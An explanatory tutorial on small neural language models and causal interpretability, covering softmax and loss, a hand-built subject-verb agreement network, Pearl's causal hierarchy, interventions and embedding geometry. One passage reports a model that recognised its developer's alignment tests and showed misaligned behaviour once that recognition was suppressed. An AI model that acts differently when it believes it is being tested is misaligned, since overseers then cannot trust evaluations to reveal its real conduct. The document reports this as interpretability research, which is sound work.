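# How to find out what a small neural language model has learned, and when the evidence is causal

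## What is a small neural language model, and why study one?

A language model is a function that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and predicts, which can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. The tokens the model reads before making a prediction are its context. If the context is "emm" and the model was trained on a list of first names, "a" should get a high probability and "q" almost none. To generate text, we draw a token at random according to these probabilities, append it to the context, and repeat.

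A neural language model computes these probabilities with layers of weighted sums. The weights, or parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them on examples of text until the predictions improve. "Small" has no fixed limit, but today it includes models with a few thousand to about a hundred million parameters. Andrej Karpathy's guide *microgpt* explains a 200-line program that trains a model with 4,192 parameters. For comparison, it lists GPT-2 at 1.6 billion parameters and modern large models at hundreds of billions.

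### Logits, softmax and loss

The network produces one score for each token in its vocabulary, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

Here y_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels in the fraction. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−y)), where y = y_1 − y_2 is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's.

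The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and ln 27, or 3.296, if the model spread its probability evenly over 27 characters. Researchers usually report the average loss over many predictions. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss.

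Training lowers the average loss in small steps. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and each parameter then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The blog post *makemore* derives the rate of change for each logit, which is p − 1 for the correct token and p for any other, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A step therefore pushes the correct logit up and the others down, and the push is strongest when the model gave a high probability to a wrong token.

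### The 2003 model of Bengio and colleagues

For a long time the standard language model was an n-gram table, which records how often each word followed each short sequence of words. This approach works poorly for longer sequences. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculate in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a full table for ten consecutive words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^50 − 1 free parameters. Nearly every long sequence in a new text is missing from the table. The table also doesn't represent similarity between words, so a sentence about a cat in a bedroom doesn't raise the probability of a sentence about a dog in a room.

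To address this, they gave each word a list of numbers, called its embedding, and trained those numbers together with the rest of the network. Similar words can then end up with similar embeddings, and because the network is a smooth function, similar embeddings lead to similar predictions. The computation for a context of n − 1 tokens has four steps.

1. Look up each context token in a matrix C, which has one row of m numbers per token in the vocabulary. All positions in the context share the same matrix.
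2. Join the embeddings end to end into one long list x, of (n − 1)m numbers. Each position has its own slice of x, so the order of the tokens survives.
3. Compute the logits: y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx).
4. Apply softmax to y.

In the third step, the matrix H and the offsets d turn x into a set of weighted sums, and the function tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is steep near zero and almost flat for inputs beyond about 2 in either direction. Each squeezed sum is called a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. The matrix U then weights the activations to give each token a score, and b adds a baseline score for each token that doesn't depend on the context. The optional term Wx connects the embeddings directly to the logits, bypassing the hidden units.

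On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, the best n-gram model reached a test perplexity of 312, and the best network on its own reached 268. The best mixture, which averaged a network's probabilities equally with those from a trigram table (counts of three-word sequences), reached 252. Removing the hidden units raised the network's perplexity from 268 to 310, so they contributed substantially. The network also gained from a longer context, while the n-gram models gained almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues reached no conclusion about the shortcut Wx. Without it, training took twice as long and ended at a slightly lower perplexity.

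### A version that learns names

The same design works on characters, and a much-copied teaching example, which began with Karpathy, trains it on 32,033 first names. The vocabulary has 27 characters, the letters a to z and a full stop that marks the start and end of a name. The notebook *makemore BatchNorm* uses 3 characters of context, embeddings of 10 numbers, 200 tanh units and no Wx term. The size follows directly:

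- C: 27 × 10 = 270
- H: 30 × 200 = 6,000
- d: 200
- U: 200 × 27 = 5,400
- b: 27

The total is 11,897 parameters. By the same kind of count, the largest network in the 2003 paper, for news text with a vocabulary of 17,964 words, has about 11.9 million, a thousand times as many.

A natural baseline is a 27-by-27 table of character pairs that predicts each character from the one before it. According to *makemore*, a table built by counting pairs in the full list of names has a loss of 2.454 nats on those same names. The network in the notebook reaches 2.124 on the names it trained on and 2.165 on held-out names. A loss of 2.454 nats corresponds to a probability of about 8.6% on the correct character, and 2.124 to about 12%. Guessing uniformly among the 27 characters gives 3.7%.

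This gain must come from the two extra characters of context and the hidden layer that combines them, rather than from using a neural network as such. In *makemore*, a network with one character of context and no hidden layer, trained by gradient steps, ended at 2.458, practically the same as the table. A table could use three characters too, but it would need 27^4 = 531,441 cells, and the whole list of names contains only 228,146 examples to fill them.

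The comparison also holds on other data. *Makemore Subreddits* (2023) trained the same architecture on the names of Reddit forums, which use 38 characters. A network with 2-number embeddings and 10 hidden units, 564 parameters in all, matched the 1,444-cell table of pairs at 2.73 nats on held-out names, and one with 200 hidden units reached 2.57. The held-out figure is the one to trust because a network can memorise its training data, as one in the same notebook did after training on only 200 examples. Its loss was 0.34 on those examples and 20.4 on new names.

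### Recurrent networks and transformers

The 2003 model uses only a fixed window of text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes its hidden units from the current embedding and its hidden activations from the previous step. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that information from the start of a text can therefore, in principle, reach the current prediction. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates, extra units that control what a memory cell takes in and what it keeps. Like the 2003 model, a transformer uses a window, usually a long one, but it weights the earlier positions differently for each prediction. Karpathy's one-layer version adds the embedding of each token to an embedding of its position. An attention step then scores every position so far for relevance to the current one, passes the scores through a softmax,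 and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. A block of 64 hidden units processes the result before the model computes the logits. This model has fewer parameters than the window model, and its loss was still about 2.37 after 1,000 training steps of one name each, so its loss is little evidence of which design is better.

### What smallness buys

Bengio and colleagues needed about three weeks on 40 processors to train for five passes over their news text. The names model trains in about 30 seconds. Training a hundred copies with different random starting weights would take under an hour, so it is practical to check whether a finding survives retraining. The starting weights affect this model's results. In *makemore BatchNorm*, the first version began training at a loss of 27.9, far worse than giving every character equal probability, because its random output weights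 put high probability on the wrong characters. Shrinking those weights before training lowered the initial loss to 3.32 and the final held-out loss from 2.165 to 2.131.

A small model can also be tested exhaustively. With 200 hidden units, a researcher can switch off each one in turn and measure the loss, and a laptop can test even all 19,900 pairs. In a model with millions of units, the researcher has to choose which ones to test, and that choice can affect the conclusion. *Pico*, a set of tools and baseline models from Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), is based on the same reasoning. Researchers can change one thing in the architecture or the training and directly observe its effect on the model. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), a software library for training small models, argues for them on the grounds that one person can still understand and change the whole model.

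A model with only three characters of context can't learn grammar or recall facts, and anything we discover about its hidden units is at most a hypothesis about a model with billions of parameters. But researchers also study single units in larger models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that around 100 neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

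### The practice network

Subject-verb agreement is a good test case because the verb's form depends on one noun, while another noun can mislead the model. In "the dogs near the fence bark", the verb must agree with "dogs", although "fence" is closer. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traced an LSTM's ability to make verbs agree to a few units that carry the subject's number, singular or plural, and another unit that appears to track the link between subject and verb across intervening nouns and verbs.

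Nobody has an answer key for a trained network that could be used to check a method of examining it. The practice network was built by hand, without training, so its workings are known and can serve as the answer key. It is small enough to work through with a pocket calculator. Its task is to choose between a singular and a plural verb, given a subject and a second noun nearer to the verb.

Each word has the embedding (s, 3g), where s is +1 for a plural word and −1 for a singular one, and g is +1 for a living thing and −1 for anything else. "Dogs" is (1, 3) and "fence" is (−1, −3). Write s1 for the number of the subject and s2 for the number of the nearer noun. There are four hidden units:

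- h1 = tanh(5 s1)
- h2 = tanh(5 s1)
- h3 = tanh(5)
- h4 = tanh(s1)

The log-odds of a plural verb are

y = 4h1 + 4h2 + 12h3 + 0h4 − 12 + 0.1 s2

This is a small version of the 2003 formula. The −12 corresponds to b, the 0.1 s2 is a weak Wx shortcut, and 4, 4, 12 and 0 are the output weights U. The first two units are identical. The third has the same activation on every input, and its contribution almost exactly cancels the −12. The fourth tracks the number of the subject, but its output weight is zero. None of the network's weights apply to g.

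The correct verb always agrees with the subject, and all combinations of s1, s2 and g are equally common, so the nearer noun carries no information about the answer. The arithmetic uses tanh(5) ≈ 0.9999 and tanh(1) ≈ 0.7616.

| Subject | Nearer noun | h1 and h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.7616 | 8.098 | 0.00030 |
| plural | singular | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.7616 | 7.898 | 0.00037 |
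| singular | plural | −0.9999 | 0.9999 | −0.7616 | −7.900 | 0.00037 |
| singular | singular | −0.9999 | 0.9999 | −0.7616 | −8.100 | 0.00030 |

y is about 8 for a plural subject and about −8 for a singular one, so the correct verb gets a probability of about 0.9997 in both cases. The average loss is 0.00034 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving each verb a probability of 0.5. A noun nearer the verb that disagrees with the subject moves y by 0.2 towards the wrong verb, compared with one that agrees, which is far too little to change the choice.

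## What makes evidence about a network causal?

Evidence about a network is causal when it comes from setting one quantity and measuring the result, and correlational when it comes from watching quantities vary together. In the practice network, the fourth hidden unit and the verb both follow the subject's number on every input, so the unit's activation matches the verb perfectly. But its output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the verb. The first unit matches the verb equally well and has a large effect on it. To tell the two units apart without seeing the weights, a researcher has to set each one to a chosen value and measure what happens to the verb.

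### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels.

1. Association: how does seeing X change what we should expect of Y? Pearl writes this as P(y | x).
2. Intervention: what happens to Y if we set X to x? This is P(y | do(x)).
3. Counterfactual: X was in fact x′ and Y was y′, so what would Y have been if X had been x? This is P(y_x | x′, y′).

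To answer a question at one level, you need information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop's records of how much customers bought at each past price don't show what would happen if it doubled its price tomorrow, because the circumstances that led to past price rises may also have affected sales.

The do-operator has an exact meaning for a hidden unit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this type of intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. In the practice network, do(h4 = v) means that we replace h4 = tanh(s1) with h4 = v and compute y as usual. In code, we run the network up to the hidden layer, overwrite h4 with v, and let the run continue.

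The table shows the average probability of a plural verb over all applicable inputs. "High" is a unit's value when the subject is plural, and "low" is its value when the subject is singular.

| Unit | Seen high | Seen low | Set high | Set low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| h4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two units look identical when we only observe them. When we set them, h1 moves the probability by 0.5 and h4 doesn't move it at all. (Setting h1 doesn't move it all the way because h2 still follows the real subject.)

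The match between h4 and the verb comes from the input. The subject's number, s1, determines h4 and also determines the verb through h1 and h2. A common cause like this is called a confounder. Every unit in a network depends on the input, as does the output, so we should expect many units to correlate with the output whether or not they contribute to it.

With ordinary data, we can sometimes remove a confounder's influence without an experiment. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, Pearl's formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). We compare cases that share the same z, then average over the values of z. But this requires cases in which x varies while z stays the same, and a network running normally never produces them. Since h4 is computed from the subject, it is never high when the subject is singular, however much text we collect. Holding the whole input fixed also fixes the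 value of every other unit, so we have to intervene to vary it.

Questions at the third level are about a single case. For "the dogs near the fence", the network gives the plural verb a probability of 0.9996. If h1 had been low on this input, y would have been −0.1 and the probability 0.47. The average of 0.25 in the table doesn't describe this sentence. A doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently, but we can run a network on the same input twice. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. It notes an exception for anyone who has the mechanisms and can simulate them, as we can with a trained network whose weights we have.

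### Five claims that need different evidence

Researchers make at least five kinds of claim about a component of a network, which may be one unit or several.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Practice network |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable from the component | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | The subject's number is decodable from h1, h2 or h4 |
| The component affects the output | Setting it changes the output on some inputs | True of h1, h2 and h3, false of h4 |
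| The output needs the component | The correct output disappears when the component no longer carries information about the input | False of h1 alone, true of h1 and h2 together |
| The component suffices for the output | Giving it the value from another input produces that input's output | False of h1 alone, true of h1 and h2 together |
| The component stands for a particular property | Setting it changes the output as that property predicts, even where rival properties predict something else | h1 and h2 together stand for the subject's number |

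The first unit, h1, affects the output, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the choice of verb. If we set h1 to 0, the correct verb still has a probability of about 0.98. If we give h1 its value from a sentence with the opposite subject, the two verbs become about equally likely. A paper that reported only "h1 has a causal effect on agreement" would be correct, but many readers would read too much into it.

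*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when we remove the component, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. It proposes testing necessity with ablation and sufficiency with an interchange intervention. In an interchange intervention, we run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the component's activation from an input that contains that information, and check whether the behaviour appears.

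The second test is weaker than the definition. If we copy h1 and h2 from a plural sentence into a singular one, y goes from −8 to 8 and the verb becomes plural. But if h1 and h2 were the only active units, with h3 at 0, y would be 8 − 12 = −4 and the verb would be singular. An interchange intervention therefore shows that a component suffices while the rest of the network works normally. This is more useful to know for most purposes, but the result depends on units outside the component.

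The fifth claim is the hardest to support. If every plural subject in our test sentences were an animal and every singular subject an inanimate object, copying h1 and h2 would give the results we'd expect if they stood for "living thing".

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often have evidence for one kind of claim but state another. They want every finding to specify the quantity the researcher is after (the estimand), the interventions allowed in measuring it, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart (the equivalence class). For a probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can predict a property, and there are no interventions. The equivalence class includes "the network uses this property" and "the property happens to be recoverable from something else the network uses".

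The main example is refusal, meaning a chat model declining a harmful request. At the first level, the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. Refusal is then decodable from the layer, but the layer may not compute it, since something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal. At the second level, a researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the layer affects refusal for the prompts tested. The layer still may not be *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal. At the third level, the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak worked and asks what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run and may not apply to others.

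Joshi and colleagues also list common ways that claims go beyond the evidence, condensed in the table. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set.

| Evidence | What it supports | What papers often claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property | The property is decodable | The model computes with the property |
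| Changing a set of components changes the behaviour | This set is one way to change the behaviour | This set is the mechanism, or the behaviour needs it |
| The output is sensitive to a word in one prompt | Sensitivity on that prompt | The word matters in the same way on other prompts |
| One direction predicts a property best | The direction is predictive | The property lies along that single direction |
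| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations well | The features are one workable description | The features are the model's own, unique set of concepts |
| A written description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates active from inactive cases | The feature stands for the concept described |

To estimate how common this is, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared each method's level with the level the wording suggested. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading, with human oversight. The wording was too strong for the method in 53.5% of cases. In 12.4% it was two levels too strong, as when a paper reports a probe result with the word "encodes". The total fell to 47% when they left out cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit".

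The range that Joshi and colleagues treat as robust, 47 to 54%, looks too narrow. When seven language models graded the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. We can probably conclude only that the share is roughly half, and that figure describes the wording of claims in a non-random sample. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it isn't evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

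The third level is the least settled part of their scheme. They count interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence in their checklist for authors, but argue in an appendix that these interventions fall short of it. They also treat "X encodes Y" as a claim about association in the checklist, but put "encodes" at the counterfactual level in the grading guide. They place necessity at the counterfactual level because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. They say it requires a structural model, meaning equations for how the variables depend on one another. This requirement is easy to meet for single units in a network we can run, because the network is such a model, but much harder for a variable like "honesty", for which nobody has the equations.

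### Is it enough that a method works?

Joshi and colleagues discuss the objection that a method needs no causal theory if it succeeds on a measurable task. They attribute this view to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The post recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The method was useful even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

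Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which fail when the data change. Google DeepMind expected such probes to generalise better than ordinary ones, but reports much the same result. The post also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions.

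The two sides therefore agree on much. The pragmatic approach has the better record on this example, since tests on new data were enough to expose the failure. Joshi and colleagues think their framework could predict failures of this kind, but say that checking such predictions in advance is future work. An intervention that works on the relevant inputs seems to be enough to change a model's behaviour, but it isn't enough to find out what the model has learned. In the practice network, for example, lowering h3 from 1 to −1/3 subtracts 16 from y and makes the verb singular in every sentence, even though h3 carries no information about number.

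### What is special about a trained network

Researchers in medicine and economics usually worry about hidden confounders, which are common causes that nobody measured. A network has none, because we can record its input and every activation. We can also set any unit to any value without disturbing the others in its layer. Geiger and colleagues point out that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because the weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But millions of such facts don't amount to an explanation a person can follow, and to get one, a researcher has to make choices that the network doesn't determine.

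One choice that can change the answer is whether to use single units, directions, or the features of a sparse autoencoder as the variables. Suppose we describe the first two units of the practice network by their average, m = (h1 + h2)/2, so that the formula for y contains 8m in place of 4h1 + 4h2. Setting m to 0 leaves the network with almost no preference between the verbs, and giving m its value from another sentence produces that sentence's verb. So m is both necessary and sufficient, while neither h1 nor h2 is necessary or sufficient alone, even though the network is the same under both descriptions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that single neurons in complex networks often have several conceptual roles, which is a reason to consider directions as well as units.

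Researchers also have to choose the replacement value. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to play chess with silent "thoughts", which are vectors the model feeds back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. The trained model chose a legal move in 61% of positions. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector, or with random noise of matching size, made no detectable difference, but replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 9%. A researcher who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relies on the content of its thoughts.

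The last choice is which inputs to average over. Setting h1 high in the practice network changes nothing when the subject is plural, and raises the probability of a plural verb by about 0.5 when the subject is singular. The average effect is 0.25 if half the test sentences have singular subjects and 0.05 if a tenth of them do. Both figures are correct, so a reported effect means little without a description of the inputs.

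### Causes in the finished network and causes in training

These interventions test how a finished network produces its output. Why training produced that network is a separate causal question that needs its own experiments. In the chess model, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, which rewarded good moves. Because the content of the model's thoughts made no difference after this training, Kshirsagar concludes that much of the improvement is in the weights, and that the main effect of silent reasoning was to shape those weights during training.

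The interventions support the first conclusion better than the second. To show that silent reasoning caused the improvement, we'd need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without silent reasoning. The nearest comparison is a model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which reached 52%. But the silent model also had an extra stage of training, which could have caused the difference.

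Shrinking the names model's output weights before training led to a lower final loss. No intervention on the finished network could have revealed this, because training had overwritten the starting weights. Finding this kind of cause requires changing the starting weights, the data or the training procedure and then training again.

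## What does the arrangement of the embeddings show?

Researchers often start with a model's embedding table, because reading it takes no experiment. Each token has one row of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. When the names model has only two numbers per character, we can plot the whole table in two dimensions. After training, the five vowels lie close together, many of the other letters form a second cluster, and q and the full stop lie far from everything else. Marimo's animated notebook *2d character embeddings* shows a similar pattern in another small network, with 16 hidden units. The vowels move closer together during training, while the space and the rare letters stay apart.

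The training data doesn't label the vowels, so the grouping must come from the way letters follow one another. It is less clear whether the network relies on the grouping. A plot of the embeddings is only correlational evidence, and the distances in it can change without changing the model's predictions.

### Distance and cosine similarity

There are two common ways to measure how close two embeddings u and v are. One is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, ‖u − v‖ = √Σ(u_i − v_i)². The other is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

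cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v = Σ u_i v_i

The sum u · v is the dot product, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. Unlike distance, it ignores length. A token's nearest neighbours are the tokens at the smallest distance or with the highest cosine similarity. If all embeddings have the same length, both measures give the same ranking.

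In the practice network, "dogs" has the embedding (1, 3), where the first number stands for plural and the second for living.

| Compared with "dogs" | Embedding | Distance | Cosine | Takes the same verb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.8 | no |
| "fences" | (1, −3) | 6 | −0.8 | yes |
| "fence" | (−1, −3) | 6.3 | −1 | no |

The nearest neighbour of "dogs" is "dog", but for this network the two words are as different as any pair can be. "Fences" is far from "dogs", but the network treats those two words identically.

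### Drawing many numbers on a flat page

The names model works better with ten numbers per character than with two, but we can't draw ten dimensions. The notebook *makemore MLP* plots only the first two coordinates of a ten-dimensional embedding table. Those two are not special, and characters that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the other eight.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a better way to choose what to draw. It subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, then finds the direction along which the points vary most. Next it finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. In PCA, each eigenvalue is the variance along its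 eigenvector's direction.

In the practice network, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore the second coordinate, which distinguishes living from non-living things and accounts for 90% of the variance. A plot of this component alone would separate animals from objects perfectly but put every singular at the same point as its plural.

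t-SNE and UMAP don't look for directions. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities of choosing each other point as a neighbour, then moves the points around on the page until the distances there give similar probabilities. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout in which linked points are close. Both can bend and tear the original arrangement in order to keep neighbours together.

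| Method | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The exact ranking under the chosen measure | Shows nothing about the overall layout, and the ranking depends on the measure |
| PCA | As much variance as a flat projection can keep. Points far apart in the plot really are far apart | Points that are close in the plot may be far apart in the directions left out |
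| t-SNE, UMAP | Mostly which points are close neighbours | The size of a cluster and the gaps between clusters mean little, and the picture changes with the settings and the random start |

t-SNE also needs a setting for roughly how many neighbours each point should have. A common choice is 30, which is more than the 27 characters of the names model. For such a small table, a list of neighbours and a PCA plot are more informative. The embedding viewer from TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, offers all three kinds of plot, and it also lists the nearest points in the original space. It's worth checking that list before believing in a cluster.

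### Why similar tokens get similar embeddings

The formula for the gradient at the logits explains much of the grouping. Take the simplest case, a network with one character of context and no hidden layer, so that the logits are y = b + Wc, where c is the character's embedding. Averaged over all the places where the character occurs, training pushes c in the direction

Wᵀ(q − p)

In this formula, q lists how often each character actually comes next, p lists the predicted probabilities, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Early in training the predictions hardly depend on the context, so p is about the same for every character. The pushes then differ only because q differs, so characters with similar successors, such as vowels in names, move in similar directions.

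Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, extend this reasoning to networks with hidden layers and to transformers. When all weights start out small, the embeddings first reflect each token's next-token frequencies, and later also statistics that involve more of the context. In a network that learned addition, the embeddings of the numbers first formed an ordered line and later split into odd and even. Yao and colleagues also computed such statistics directly from ordinary text. In those statistics, weekdays already formed a cycle and related nouns formed clusters, so at least some of the structure people find in embeddings is present in the text itself.

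Their theory applies only partly to the names model. It assumes small starting values, which for a table of 27 characters means a standard deviation below about 0.19, and *makemore MLP* starts with a standard deviation of 1. An embedding also changes only when its character appears in the context, so a rare character can stay close to its random starting point. The letter q may lie on its own only because few names contain it. If so, q should land elsewhere when we retrain the model from different random numbers, and the vowels should still end up together.

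### Why the months form a circle

The most complete account of embedding geometry concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that trains embeddings only to predict which words occur near which others. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a result that Karkada and other colleagues published in 2025. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur within the same stretch of text. Define a matrix M with the entries

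M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ ln(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

The expression on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If they occur together twice as often as chance, M_ij is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. The approximation gets worse as the rate at which they occur together moves further from chance. For two words that never occur together, M_ij is −2 and the logarithm is minus infinity.

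The 2025 result is that models like word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of M. Coordinate μ of the embedding of word i is

w_i(μ) = √|λ_μ| · φ_μ(i)

where φ_μ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue, λ_μ. An embedding with d numbers keeps the first d eigenvectors. If d is large enough and M has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two embeddings is exactly M_ij. The geometry is then a restatement of which words occur together.

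Now suppose that for two months, M_ij depends only on the interval between them, counted the short way round the year. Write it as C(i − j). January and February then have the same value as November and December, and each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is the row above it shifted by one place. Consider a pattern that assigns month j the value cos(2πkj/12), so that it completes k cycles in a year. Multiplying it by the table gives

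Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12), where λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

Multiplying C by the pattern gives the same pattern times a single number, so the pattern is an eigenvector. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. The matching sine pattern is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Each month's two coordinates are therefore proportional to the cosine and sine of the same angle, which places the months on a circle. For k = 1, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart.

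You can check this by hand with the four seasons. Let C be 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. Then λ_1 = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and λ_2 = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The constant pattern, k = 0, drops out when PCA subtracts the average. The first two coordinates put spring at (0.84, 0), summer at (0, 0.84), autumn at (−0.84, 0) and winter at (0, −0.84). The third coordinate alternates between 0.22 and −0.22, so in three dimensions the circle bends up and down like the rim of a saddle. Researchers had noticed such "ripples" in large language models before anyone had explained them. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows a circle because the slowest pattern has the largest eigenvalue whenever C falls off smoothly with the interval. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as years of history, a similar argument gives an open curve.

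Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the assumption about intervals on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. A table with one value per interval accounted for 87% of the variation in how often the months occur together. The first four principal components of the embeddings matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle, where the theory gives 30, and 66 degrees on the second, where it gives 60.

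### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle came only from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, by deleting the month–month entries of the matrix M. Their abstract describes a broader change, removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. That would also have changed how often the months occur with other words.

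The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out May, which is also an ordinary verb.) The dot products between the new embeddings came close to the deleted values. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary has enough information to order the months. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, and deleting a block of only 144 entries has little effect on them.

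They also tested this explanation. They could recover the order of the months from a matrix of the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, still without any month–month entries, but not when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words. This is causal evidence about how the circle arises, because they changed the statistics and observed a different geometry. It shows that the months' co-occurrences with each other aren't necessary, and that co-occurrences with seasonal words can replace them.

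The proofs cover models like word2vec. The predicted curves also match the representations inside large language models, but those models adjust a word's representation to its context, which the theory doesn't describe. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer.

### Different embeddings, identical predictions

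Suppose we have found a circle or a cluster in the embeddings of a particular model. How much of it is a fact about what the model does? In the 2003 model of Bengio and colleagues, two sets of weights read the embeddings: H, which leads to the hidden units, and the optional shortcut W. We can split H into one block for each position in the context, so that Hx = H_1 c_1 + H_2 c_2 + …, where c_p is the embedding of the token at position p. Now choose any matrix A that has an inverse. Replace every embedding c with Ac, and every block H_p with H_p A⁻¹. Each hidden unit then receives

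(H_p A⁻¹)(A c) = H_p c

which is what it received before. The same replacement works for W. Every activation and every prediction stays the same on every possible input, so no test of the model's behaviour can distinguish the two tables. But the dot product of two embeddings has changed from uᵀv to uᵀAᵀAv. The cosines therefore change too, unless A is a rotation or reflection, with or without a uniform change of scale.

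Suppose A triples the first coordinate of the practice network and divides the second by three. To undo this, we divide the weights that read the subject's number by three. They go from 5 to 5/3 in the first two units and from 1 to 1/3 in the fourth. We also reduce the shortcut from 0.1 to 0.033.

| | Original table | Rescaled table |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "dogs" | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Cosine of "dogs" and "dog" | 0.8 | −0.8 |
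| Cosine of "dogs" and "fences" | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance due to living or non-living | 90% | 10% |
| y for two plural nouns | 8.098 | 8.098 |

The nearest neighbour of "dogs" is now "fences", and the first principal component now corresponds to grammatical number. Someone who saw only the two tables would think they described two different networks.

Adding the same list of numbers to every embedding is equally harmless, because the offsets d and b can compensate for it. It also changes the cosines, but not the PCA results, because PCA subtracts the average first.

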